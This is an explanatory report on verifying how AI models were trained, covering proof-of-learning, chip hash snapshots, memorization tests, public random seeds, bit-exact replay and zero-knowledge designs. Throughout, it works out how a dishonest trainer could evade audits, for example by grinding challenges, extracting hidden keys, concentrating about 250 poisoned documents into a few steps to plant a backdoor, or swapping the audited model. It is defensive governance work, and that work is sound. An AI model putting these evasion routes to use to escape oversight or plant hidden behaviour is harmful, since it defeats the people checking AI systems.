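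A random draw would have fixed only the first weakness. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed a scalable proof-of-learning that resists attacks as an unsolved problem. Chang and colleagues argue that the earlier schemes were quickly broken because they relied on intuition about what a forgery looks like. In their scheme, the verifier constructs artificial data that would lead to a similar sequence of checkpoints, trains new models on these data, and measures the models' accuracy. If several parties claim the same model, the one whose record gives the highest accuracy wins. This suits an ownership dispute better than a regulator's audit, where there is usually no rival record to compare.

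### Snapshots from the chips

Shavit proposed collecting evidence from the hardware as well as from the trainer. In his design, specialised AI chips occasionally log a hash of the weights in their memory. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, and for every logged hash the trainer must supply a training record that leads to those weights. A hidden training run would leave hashes that the trainer could not match to any acceptable record.

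The chips have to log hashes of the weights at random times, because a trainer that knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each snapshot. Once a chip has stored the hash, the time of the snapshot no longer needs to be secret.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 3,800 of them for a forbidden month-long training run. If each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average, 95% of those 3,800 hold one by the end of the month. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and 63 inspections give a 90% chance of finding it. Detecting a smaller run takes many more inspections, since fewer chips hold evidence. The inspectors also have to know about every chip the company owns and be able to detect tampering, so Shavit adds physical inspections and a register of chip owners.

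Shavit suggests that the trainer commit to its data and settings before training begins. The trainer doesn't know then what weights the chips will record, so it can't easily fabricate a record that leads to them. He also sees an advantage in inspectors keeping a private collection of tests, as the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its methods secret, because a trainer would have to commit to its record without knowing the tests. But a secret test, unlike a fresh random challenge, becomes much less useful if it leaks.

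Shavit left open how to check a training record reliably without repeating the whole training run. Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, took up this problem later in 2023.

### Testing what the model has just learned

Choi and colleagues looked for a check cheap enough to apply to every stretch. When a language model trains on a text, it becomes better at predicting that text than comparable texts it has not seen. They found that this advantage peaks right after the model trains on the text and then fades. For a text $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they measure it as

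$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on unseen texts}-\text{loss on }d,$$

where the loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. If a record claims that the model trained on certain texts in the seventh stretch, their average $M$ should be highest at the seventh checkpoint. The verifier only has to run the model on a small sample of the texts, which takes far less computing than training on them again.

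The same idea gives an upper limit on how much of the claimed data the trainer skipped. The verifier records how much $M$ rose for each text during a stretch and finds the level below which a tenth of the unseen texts fall. Skipped texts behave like unseen ones, so about a tenth of them should also fall below this level. If the trainer skipped a share $\lambda$ of the claimed texts, at least $\lambda/10$ of all the claimed texts should be below it. For example, if the verifier finds 2% of the claimed texts there, the trainer skipped at most 20% of the data.

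Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. They simulated trainers that skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a stretch of training. Using a 1% sample of the data, the test consistently distinguished even the small omissions from honest training. The test gives only an upper limit, so they recommend replaying a suspicious stretch before accusing anyone.

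They also joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the data used before it. They then smoothed the jump by inserting averages of the two models as false checkpoints, but these failed the test because no training had produced them.

Secretly added data is harder to find, because the verifier can't test texts it doesn't know about. Adding 50% more text of the same kind to a stretch of training, or 5% more of a different kind (computer code), made no visible difference to the memorization test, but it moved the weights unusually far, which would lead the verifier to replay that stretch. Both checks could miss a modest amount of data added in a few stretches, so the method can't rule out a small amount of copyrighted text or a few examples that plant a hidden behaviour.

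The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training. The temporary overfitting was clearer in larger models, up to the 1 billion weights tested, but seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Srivastava and colleagues object that models may not always overfit temporarily.

### Letting a public draw set the seed

The replay and memorization tests use randomness to decide what to check. Public randomness can also supply the seed for the training run itself. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so a trainer that chooses the seed can manipulate both.

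The order of the data alone can change the result. Suppose the toy model has no velocity and moves its weight halfway towards each data point. Starting from 0, the weight ends at 5 if the model sees 4 and then 8, but at 4 if it sees 8 and then 4. Both runs use the same data and would pass a replay. In a real model, a trainer could look for a starting point or an order that pushes the weights in a direction it wants.

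Choi and colleagues therefore derive the seed from the data:

$$s=H\big(H(d_1),\,H(d_2),\,\ldots,\,H(d_a),\,s_{\text{rand}}\big).$$

The trainer chooses only $s_{\text{rand}}$, a 32-bit number that lets it run several experiments on the same data. Changing a single bit in any of the texts $d_1,\ldots,d_a$ produces a completely different data order. The trainer therefore can't design data to suit a particular order, and the researchers argue that it is practically impossible to find a second dataset that would produce the same final weights under honest training.

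But the trainer can still try about 4.3 billion values of $s_{\text{rand}}$, and this is enough to find an order with some modest advantage. Suppose it wants five particular documents to fall in the last tenth of the training data. A random order does this about once in 100,000 draws, so a short search finds one. As with a sampled audit, the remedy is to take the draw out of the trainer's hands:

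1. The trainer commits to the data, the training code and its settings.
2. A beacon publishes a random value at a time agreed in advance. Hashing this value together with the commitment gives the seed.
3. The trainer trains the model and registers a hash of each checkpoint as it goes along.
4. A second public value, published after the last checkpoint, picks the stretches that the verifier replays.

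As with any public challenge, each value must be unpredictable until the trainer has completed the step before it, and the trainer may make only one commitment per draw. Training runs sometimes crash and restart, so the parties must agree beforehand when a restart may keep the old seed and how to record restarts that need a new one.

Developers also add data during training. Choi and colleagues handle this by deriving a new seed for each new batch of data, provided the batch is large enough. Their method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model's own answers become the training data, because the trainer can't commit to answers that don't exist yet. The trainer could still commit to the questions and use a publicly drawn seed to sample the answers. A replay would then have to reproduce the answers as well as the training steps.

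### Why an honest trainer can fail a replay

Even with the right data, code and seed, a replay may not give the recorded result. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Srivastava and colleagues give an example with 32-bit numbers, in which adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in a different order changes the last bit of the sum.

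A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and the split depends on the type of GPU, the software and the batch size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) distinguishes two cases that people often confuse. In the first, a program lets threads add their partial sums in whatever order they finish, so even the same machine can give different results on different runs. In the second, a program always gives the same result under the same conditions, but a different one if, for example, the batch size changes. Most of the programs Cankaya tested were of the second kind, though the tests covered only programs that run finished models, not programs that train them.

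Fixing the order of additions may not be enough if the hardware differs. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) explains that the matrix units in AI chips don't follow the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, so the same matrix instruction can give different results on different generations of GPU.

Tiny differences grow over thousands of training steps. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier on three types of GPU with the same software, data order and seed, and with the software's deterministic settings on. The three models had similar accuracy, from 89.9% to 90.7%, but gave clearly different scores to the same picture.

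### How close is close enough?

A verifier can accept small differences but must set a limit. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between original and recomputed weights for several small models. For one image model, replaying a step on the same type of GPU gave a gap of about $10^{-8}$. With deterministic settings, the gap was exactly zero on the same type of GPU but about $10^{-6}$ between two types.

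They describe how this could hurt an honest trainer. A verifier tests its own GPU, sees gaps of $10^{-8}$, and uses that as the limit. The trainer used another type of GPU, so its record differs by up to $10^{-6}$, a hundred times the limit, and fails.

A generous limit, however, helps forgers. Suliman and colleagues also tested published methods for replacing the data in a record with other data that would produce nearly the same weights. Replacing a whole batch usually produced a gap at least 10,000 times as large as honest noise, so a well-chosen limit would expose the forgery. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, honest gaps were larger, and forged gaps were only about 100 times as large as honest ones. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 sometimes produced a gap no larger than honest noise.

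Small deviations can also add up, because the verifier starts every replay from the trainer's own checkpoint. If the verifier accepts a difference of 0.0001 from the recomputed result in each stretch, a run of 1,000 stretches can pass every check and still end with weights 0.1 away from where honest training would have led, or further if later steps amplify the difference.

If the verifier requires an exact match, it only has to compare two hashes. The parties have no error tolerance to argue about, and anyone with the data and a suitable machine can confirm a mismatch. Refereed delegation needs an exact match anyway. A trainer that can reproduce its run exactly can also delete most of its checkpoints after hashing them and recompute any that the verifier requests. But requiring an exact match is fair only if the trainer and verifier can reproduce each other's arithmetic.

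### The cost of matching every bit

Srivastava and colleagues achieve this by recording how the trainer rounded. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the differences between GPUs' results. Occasionally two GPUs' results still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the trainer's GPU gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, for example, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor then rounds down too.

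The auditor must not copy every rounding direction. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, an auditor that gets 2.9999 and copies that direction ends up with 2. The trainer therefore records a direction only if its value is close to a rounding boundary.

With this method, Srivastava and colleagues reproduced complete training runs exactly across all three types of GPU. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the rounding log took up about 20 megabytes per step, or 200 gigabytes for 10,000 steps. The auditor needed only around 20 of the recorded directions in each step, but nobody could tell in advance which ones. A dishonest trainer that knows the auditor's GPU could choose some of these directions to its advantage. It can gain little from this, because it still has to use the agreed data and settings.

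Arun and colleagues point out that the method assumes all differences stay within the extra digits, which isn't guaranteed. Their software library, RepOps, instead fixes the order of the additions. It computes different entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds the terms of each entry one after another. With RepOps, training a language model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the older and smaller T4. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and training on a single GPU, whereas developers train large models on thousands of GPUs, mostly with shorter numbers.

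Developers now have their own reason to want exact repeatability, because it makes faults easier to find. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes software that makes both training and running its model deterministic, with "minimal performance overhead". The software is also batch-invariant, meaning that a text gives the same result whatever else is in its batch. DeepSeek had to replace NVIDIA's standard matrix library, which lacks this property. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek gives each of the GPU's processing units its own buffer during training and adds up the buffers in a fixed order.

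Yang and colleagues also worked out the order in which NVIDIA's closed library adds numbers, and wrote a replacement that matches it bit for bit on three recent types of GPU. In a separate test, they made a compiler enforce a fixed order of additions, and 19 of 27 small GPU programs ran within 10% of their normal speed.

The slowdown has also shrunk for running models, which matters for reinforcement learning because the record includes the model's own answers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that batch-invariant software from the company Thinking Machines Lab added about 61.5% to running time in 2025, and that another team soon reduced this to about 34%. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the answers and another trains on them, and the two can disagree about how likely each word was. *Detent* (2026), a system that adds batch invariance to widely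 used software for running models on several GPUs, lists four other systems that make the two programs agree exactly.

Cankaya shows that a verifier may not need the same hardware. He wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU. In a test on one block of a small language model, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched. The company running the model can use its normal software at full speed, as long as it avoids programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order. It only has to record the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among GPUs, and the batch size at each step. He estimates that checking 3,200 responses a day from a large model would take at least 30 server processors.

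The rounding errors can then serve as evidence that a company used different hardware or software from what it reported. However, Cankaya's program only imitates running a finished model. Training also involves working backwards through the network and combining results from many GPUs, and some common programs for this still add numbers in an unpredictable order.

A verifier that wants to replay a large training run exactly therefore still does best with the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer. Shavit thought it might be difficult to maintain such machines on neutral ground, where a trainer could let inspectors replay its work without giving away its data.

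## How do recent designs for checking training draw their challenges, and what do they still hide?

Inspectors may not need a neutral cluster to check a training run. Recent designs have the trainer's own machines replay selected steps, use a cryptographic proof instead of a replay, or have the verifier replay on different hardware and accept small differences. All of them make the trainer commit to something in advance, but they differ in who draws the challenge and in what has to stay secret until the draw. Some of these secrets protect only the trainer's data and weights, but a trainer that learned one of the others could evade the check.

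### A hidden key on the trainer's own machine

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a way for researchers to show which data they trained a model on without anyone else repeating the training. A checking program runs alongside the training code on the trainer's machine and does the following for every step:

1. Before the step, it records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch of data.
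2. The trainer runs the step, and the program records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The program hashes these records together with the previous ones and a hidden key, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.
4. If the number is at most 0.01, the program runs the step again, using the training function that the trainer declared at the start, and compares the results.

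The program signs each record and links it to the previous one. The trainer can stream the records to a website, which checks them as they arrive. Checking takes one processor core and a fixed amount of memory, and the verifier never runs any training. Because the replay happens on the trainer's own machine, differences between types of GPU can't cause a false alarm.

As in the Fiat-Shamir transform, the challenge comes from a hash of what the trainer has just committed to, but here the hash uses a secret key. With an ordinary hash, the trainer could grind, changing its commitment until the challenge missed the bad steps. At a checking rate of 1%, this would take only 1.01 tries per bad step on average. The key prevents this because only the checking program can compute the hash, and the program switches to a new key after each commitment.

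But the key has to stay hidden from a trainer that controls the machine it is stored on. Liu and Sharma's software relies on white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that people who can read all its code still can't extract its keys. They call this an engineering assumption. They asked an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, to forge a valid record for a model with undeclared training data, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not do a full professional security audit.

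Their proofs assume a stronger safeguard, such as a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. But whoever runs a zkVM can see the program's inputs, so a zkVM on its own would not hide the key from a trainer running it. The program also derives each new key from the last, so a trainer that extracted the program's secrets at one step could predict every later challenge. It could also sign false records.

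The public learns less than the checking program does, because it sees only hashes of short passages and not the training code or text. Anyone who has a passage, such as a benchmark question, can hash it and look for a match. The tested models had between 100 million and 2 billion weights. For the largest, on two data-centre GPUs, the system increased the time for each step by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%.

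### What the weight fingerprint can miss

The fingerprint of the weights covers only a sketch of them, which is much faster to record than the full set. The program multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a few fixed vectors and hashes the results. Suppose a row has two weights, 2 and 1, and the only vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The sketch is $0.6\times2+0.8\times1=2$. Changing either weight alone changes the sketch, but changing them to 6 and −2 leaves it the same, because $3.6-1.6=2$. With $l$ vectors, a change must alter at least $l+1$ weights in some row to leave the sketch intact.

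The vectors appear in the public record, so a trainer could search for a harmful change that the sketch misses. Liu and Sharma used an optimizer to search a model with 100 million weights for a change that would alter its predictions on one set of 64-token texts while preserving both the sketch and the predictions on another set. In one version of the test, they allowed only changes that would leave the sketch exactly the same without rounding error.

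The sketch still detected every altered model in the plots, at a tolerance of about one part in 100,000. Keeping the sketch error small also limited how far the optimizer could shift the chosen predictions without making the others worse. In the version with restricted changes, however, only rounding could have revealed the trainer's changes, so the result may not hold for another number format or a more careful attack. The record also contains an ordinary hash of each released checkpoint, which gives released models a second safeguard.

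### How many bad steps does an attack need?

When the program replays a step, it compares the entire optimizer state with the recorded one. Training on undeclared data with Adam changes that state, so replaying that step would expose it. But the program replays only about one step in a hundred, so it misses all of $k$ bad steps with probability $0.99^k$, which is 99% for a single bad step and about 8% for 250. A step is bad only if it breaks the declared rule. If a trainer uses undeclared data once and then follows the rule from the altered weights, the run has one bad step, however long it continues.

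Liu and Sharma's formal guarantee is weaker still for a trainer that tampers with the weights alone. In the worst case, the change does not affect the sketch or the optimizer state, so the replay can reveal it only by comparing one randomly chosen weight. If the change affects 100 of 100 million weights, the probability of catching that step is one in 100 million.

In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the system replayed 1% of steps, as in the formula, and caught added, removed and substituted data with near certainty at any amount they considered enough to poison a model. But they spread the changes evenly over the run, which produces many bad steps. A trainer could instead put all its undeclared data into a few steps.

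Research on poisoning suggests that a trainer may need little data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents could do it, and that the number was roughly the same for models with 600 million weights and models with 13 billion. A batch for a large model often holds millions of tokens, so all 250 documents could fit in one batch.

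| Poisoned documents in each bad step | Bad steps | Chance that the program replays none of them | Average number of training runs needed to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 8% | 12.3 |
| 10 | 25 | 78% | 1.3 |
| 50 | 5 | 95% | 1.05 |
| 250 | 1 | 99% | 1.01 |

Souly and colleagues scattered their documents through the training data, so 250 may not be enough when a trainer packs them together. Even if the trainer needed 2,500 and put 250 in each step, only ten steps would be bad, and the trainer would have a 90% chance of escaping detection.

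The last column also bears on Liu and Sharma's claim that, at a 1% checking rate, a trainer would need about 100 full training runs to get a false record past the check, which they call impractical. The 1% is the chance that the program replays a given step, not the chance that a false record survives. With $k$ bad steps, the trainer needs $1/0.99^k$ runs on average, which reaches 100 only when $k$ is about 458. Small attacks usually succeed on the first run, while the protection against larger ones comes from another of their rules, which has the verifier register one attempt per run and treat an abandoned run as a failure.

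Replaying more steps would help against some of these attacks. If the program replayed 1.8% of the steps, the chance of missing all 250 bad steps would fall to 1%. To reach the same chance with only five bad steps, it would have to replay 60% of the run.

### A seed that stays sealed until the end

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes giving the secret to the auditor instead of hiding it on the trainer's machine. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash covering its dataset, starting weights and a description of the training procedure. The auditor publishes a commitment to a random seed.

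At every step, the trainer's GPUs hash six tables of intermediate numbers from each layer and add the hashes to a public chain. Devices on the network cables also hash the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to invent a record of computing that never happened. When training ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain to freeze the record, and only then reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the trainer must prove correct.

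The trainer can't redraw the challenge, because the auditor fixed the seed before training began and accepts only one frozen record. But the auditor must keep the seed secret for the whole run, as with any sealed seed. If the seed selects 1,000 of 100,000 steps and the trainer learns it early, the trainer knows which 99,000 steps won't be checked and can falsify them.

Storage is another difficulty. One copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore also describe a version that divides the run into windows. At the end of each window, the auditor freezes that part of the record, and the trainer proves the sampled items before deleting the data. A new sealed seed can supply the challenge for each window, or the parties can agree beforehand to use a public beacon so that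 nobody has to guard a seed.

To answer a challenge, the trainer reruns the sampled step and feeds the intermediate numbers to a zkVM, which proves that they match the committed hashes and follow from one another. The auditor sees neither the data nor the weights, and learns little about the model's design beyond its number of layers and approximate size.

Earlier proof systems convert a model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPUs performed. This design is meant to prove the GPUs' own rounded arithmetic. Since rounding rules out an exact Freivalds test, the zkVM recomputes individual entries, by default 4,605 from each matrix product. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about $10^{-20}$. That chance rises to 1% if 0.1% of the entries are wrong, and to 63% if 0.01% are wrong.

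The choice of steps is a much larger source of error. With 1,000 sampled steps, a trainer that falsifies 1% of the steps escapes detection about once in 23,000 attempts, but a single bad step in a run of 100,000 steps goes undetected 99% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this and describe sparse auditing as a way to detect cheating in bulk.

Issuing 500 to 1,000 random challenges would add an estimated \$7 million to \$14 million to a run that costs \$100 million. The proposed budget is for a cheaper mix of proofs, at \$326,000. Only ten of these proofs cover a complete step, and the thousands of others each cover a single operation or a few layers.

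Some claims can be checked with far fewer challenges. Suppose a trainer tries to appear below a legal limit on computing by declaring only half of the data it used. Half of its steps then use examples missing from the committed dataset. If the auditor opens the inputs at seven random steps, it finds such an example more than 99% of the time. If the trainer hides only 10% extra data, the auditor has to open 49 steps to reach the same detection rate. The network devices would expose undeclared extra steps, because each step sends traffic between machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that auditing a claim about total computing would cost \$15,000 to \$25,000.

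They have measured only a small part of this system. On eight H100 GPUs, they trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights so that repeated runs would give exactly the same numbers. Making the runs repeatable slowed training by 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% for texts of 8,192. Their hashing code added another 1.6% to 3.3%, which they hope to reduce to between 0.5% and 1.5%.

The remaining figures are estimates, including a total slowdown of 2% to 10% for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, seven hours on 1,024 GPUs to prove one complete step, and a working prototype within about 36 months. These depend on assumptions about how fast a zkVM can handle GPU arithmetic, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not yet tested. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the backward pass that works out how to change each weight)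 for a language model in the GPUs' own arithmetic, which nobody had demonstrated. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

### A draw that needs no secret

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) draws the sample without any hidden value. A customer pays a provider to fine-tune a model and publishes the starting model, the data, the settings and all the random seeds. The provider saves the training state at regular intervals. After training, it posts two Merkle roots on a blockchain, one for the final model and one for the saved states.

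The audit's seed is a hash of both roots and a public random value that appears only later, such as a future block's hash or a beacon's output. Anyone can then work out which intervals the audit will cover. The provider could redraw the sample only if it were allowed to post a second set of roots.

A committee replays the selected intervals on its own GPUs, so its results may differ slightly from the provider's even when the provider is honest. Each member computes the gradient, which shows how the model's error would change with each weight, at both the end of its own replay and the end state that the provider recorded. It then checks the differences between the two gradients at many percentiles, such as the median and the 90th, each with its own limit. Su and colleagues set these limits by running honest training on ten types of GPU, and then tripled them.

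They designed the test this way because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights. In their strongest attack, the provider adds the largest push towards a chosen wrong prediction that the check allows at every step. The attack always succeeded on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, when the check used a distance limit like the one in the original proof-of-learning scheme, with intervals of 2,000 steps. It changed none of the 100 predictions it targeted when the check used the gradient limits.

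That success rate of zero applies only to intervals that the committee opens. In one setting that Su and colleagues recommend, a run of a million steps has 500 intervals and the committee opens 25 of them. A provider that cheats in one interval therefore has a 95% chance that nobody replays it. In a separate experiment, manipulating 100 steps, few enough to fit easily into one 2,000-step interval, was enough to change a chosen prediction. This worked for all ten targets and hardly affected the model's benchmark scores.

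Su and colleagues rely on a deposit to deter such cheating. With 5% of intervals opened, they calculate that \$493 is enough in their example, where the provider would cheat mainly to save computing. A customer with more at stake would need a much larger deposit. If a backdoor in one interval were worth \$1 million to the provider, the deposit would have to be about \$21 million by the same formula.

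The loose comparison can also cause an honest provider to fail. When Su and colleagues applied limits from one dataset to training on another, the check wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals. At that rate, if such errors are independent, an honest provider with 25 opened intervals would fail the audit 24% of the time. The false rejection rate was far lower in most of their tests, and zero in many.

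At that setting, the system adds 14.3% to the computing needed for training, as measured when fine-tuning only about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. More than half of the committee must be honest. The system does not protect the customer's data, because committee members need it for the replay. This openness lets anyone repeat the draw, but it would rule the method out for most commercial training runs.

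### Test questions that arrive after the commitment

An auditor can also test the finished model instead of its training record. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol for this:

1. The auditor decides what to measure and which results are acceptable. It might require that the model's average loss on unseen text stay below a certain value.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
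3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights give the claimed result.

The auditor can choose any texts, random or not. The trainer must not learn them before step 2, or it could train the model on them. After step 3 they are public, and the trainer can train its next model on them, so the auditor needs new texts for every checkpoint.

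The weights and training data stay hidden from the auditor. The same protocol can compare a model with an earlier checkpoint, measure whether it works equally well for two groups, or check for an unusually low loss on a particular passage, which suggests that the model has memorized it. But the protocol doesn't show how the trainer obtained the weights, so a company that had stolen them would also pass.

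This approach takes far less computing than proving the training, because the proof covers only one run of the finished model. Liang and colleagues report that, for texts of 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. These figures cover the main operations, which the researchers measured separately. The proof uses a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, so its results can differ slightly from the original model's.

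### Proving every step

A trainer could avoid the problem of the single bad step by proving every step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) does this for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The trainer first commits to the dataset, the starting weights and the settings, then proves that each step followed the rules and combines the proofs into one.

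The system's "public" and "private" sampling modes govern the choice of training examples, not the choice of steps to audit. In public mode, anyone can use a published seed to work out which examples each step should have used. In private mode, the trainer hides the selection and proves only that the examples belong to the committed dataset and respect agreed quotas, such as a maximum of 5% medical texts. The order of the data can affect the model, and the public seed prevents the trainer from manipulating that order only if someone else draws the seed. In private mode, the verifier can't see the order.

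With 2,048-token texts, each step takes 16.8 seconds to prove for the smaller of two LoRA settings and 31.2 seconds for the larger. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 47 or 87 hours. The finished proof takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. When Akgül and colleagues altered the learning rate in some runs, the proof failed each time. Their approximate arithmetic raises the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

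Other systems also take a long time to produce proofs. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, VeriLoRA needs about 250 seconds to prove one LoRA step for a model with 13 billion weights, so 10,000 steps would take about 29 days on the same hardware. Proofs that cover the training of all the weights exist only for much smaller models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes less than a second per update for 10 million weights. Liang and colleagues put the time for VGG-11, a small image classifier, at about 15 minutes per step, somewhat below the figure given earlier.

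For the largest models, there are only estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite one suggesting that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. With their own method, proving one training step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would cost roughly \$14,000, and the proof would check only a sample of the numbers in the step. Proving all 100,000 steps at that price would cost \$1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training.

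### The designs side by side

| Design | What the trainer commits to | Who or what draws the challenge, and when | Could the trainer redraw it? | Secret that the check relies on | What stays private | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma | Fingerprints before and after each step | A keyed hash of those fingerprints, right after the step | Yes, if it extracts the key or can restart unnoticed | The key, throughout the run | Training code and text, from the public | Models with 100 million to 2 billion weights |
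| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Data, procedure, starting weights and numbers from every step | The auditor's sealed seed, which it opens after freezing the record | No | The seed, until the freeze (none with a beacon) | Data, weights and most of the model's design, from the auditor | Slowdown for a model with 7 billion weights; no training proofs yet |
| Su and colleagues | Saved states and the final model | A hash of the commitments and a later public value | Only if it may post again | None | Nothing | Fine-tuning of four models, the largest with 4 billion weights |
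| Akgül and colleagues | Data, settings and starting weights | No draw of steps, because the trainer proves them all | Not applicable, but a trainer that picks the seed can choose the order of the data | None | Training examples and, in private mode, their order | LoRA fine-tuning in two sizes |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished weights | The auditor chooses test texts after the commitment | No | The test texts, until the commitment | Weights and training data, from the auditor | Main operations of models with 1.1 to 13 billion weights |

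## What can a challenge to a committed training record not show?

A challenge can only test what the trainer committed to. Suppose a company trains two models, registers a complete and accurate record of one, and never mentions the other. The replay will match the record whichever steps the verifier draws, so the company passes. Drawing more steps, or even proving every step, wouldn't reveal the second model.

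The trainer might run a second model on machines that the verifier knows about, perhaps on a tenth of the chips or only at night, or on machines that the verifier doesn't know about. It might also submit a consistent record of a run that didn't produce the model in its product. For example, a company could train a clean model for the auditors and sell a different one under the same name. The verifier can detect this swap by comparing the hash of the model in use with that of the last checkpoint in the record, if it can find out which model is in use.

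A record can also overstate how much work the machines did. *Seal, Then Sample* cites a 2026 attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a prover commits to secret weights so simple that running the model takes almost no computing. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the prover did the advertised amount of work. A trainer could claim that such a job kept its chips busy all month when they were doing something else.

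To find omissions, a verifier needs evidence that the trainer didn't write. Shavit's proposed chips would provide some by logging snapshots of their own memory. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the traffic on a data centre's cables to support their proofs.

### Hashing everything that leaves the building

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a verification system built around network traffic. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and describes the paper as a working draft. The system is meant for a treaty between rivals such as the United States and China. Such a treaty might allow only approved models or ban certain uses. Cankaya assumes that the prover is a government that conspires with all its companies to break the rules unnoticed, and that the verifier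 is a government that wants to steal the prover's weights and code.

The system works as follows:

1. Inspectors install network taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. A tap copies the passing traffic without interrupting it.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small batches without interpreting it. Only the hashes leave the site, and both sides store them.
3. The prover keeps the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that says which hashes belong to which job.
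4. Later, the verifier names random portions of the hashes.
5. The prover feeds the matching traffic into a sealed room on its own site, along with the details needed for a replay. Computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes, run the job again, and test whether it followed the rules.
6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, it can be as short as the list of hashes they checked.

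The verifier can announce its choice openly. It can also recheck old hashes with better software for as long as the prover keeps the data, so a cheating prover has to produce a record that will also pass checks developed later.

The two governments don't trust each other's electronics. Researchers have shown that a chip maker can sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore puts at least three sets of computers in the room, from different suppliers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All three receive the same data, and nothing leaves unless their answers match. Both governments have to trust only simple parts that they can inspect, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted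 Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to the tap, where processors that the two governments don't both trust double-check the hashes.

The replay does rely on briefly keeping the prover's claimed output secret from the chips that redo the computation. Each side can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy computing, even if it doesn't trust them. A small trusted device gives the chips the inputs and compares their result with the claimed output itself. It withholds the claimed output from the chips because a sabotaged chip that knew it could return it without doing the computation.

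### What the challenges leave to the guards

The random challenges test only the traffic that the taps recorded. Other parts of the system have to make sure that no traffic bypassed the taps.

| What the verifier wants to know | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Does the prover's stored traffic match the hashes? | A public random challenge |
| Did the declared program produce this output? | A public random challenge, and a replay on computers that each side supplies |
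| Did all the traffic pass through a tap? | Inspected cables, enclosures, sensors and guards |
| Did the machines do other work as well? | Challenges to their memory, and estimates of how busy the declared work kept them |
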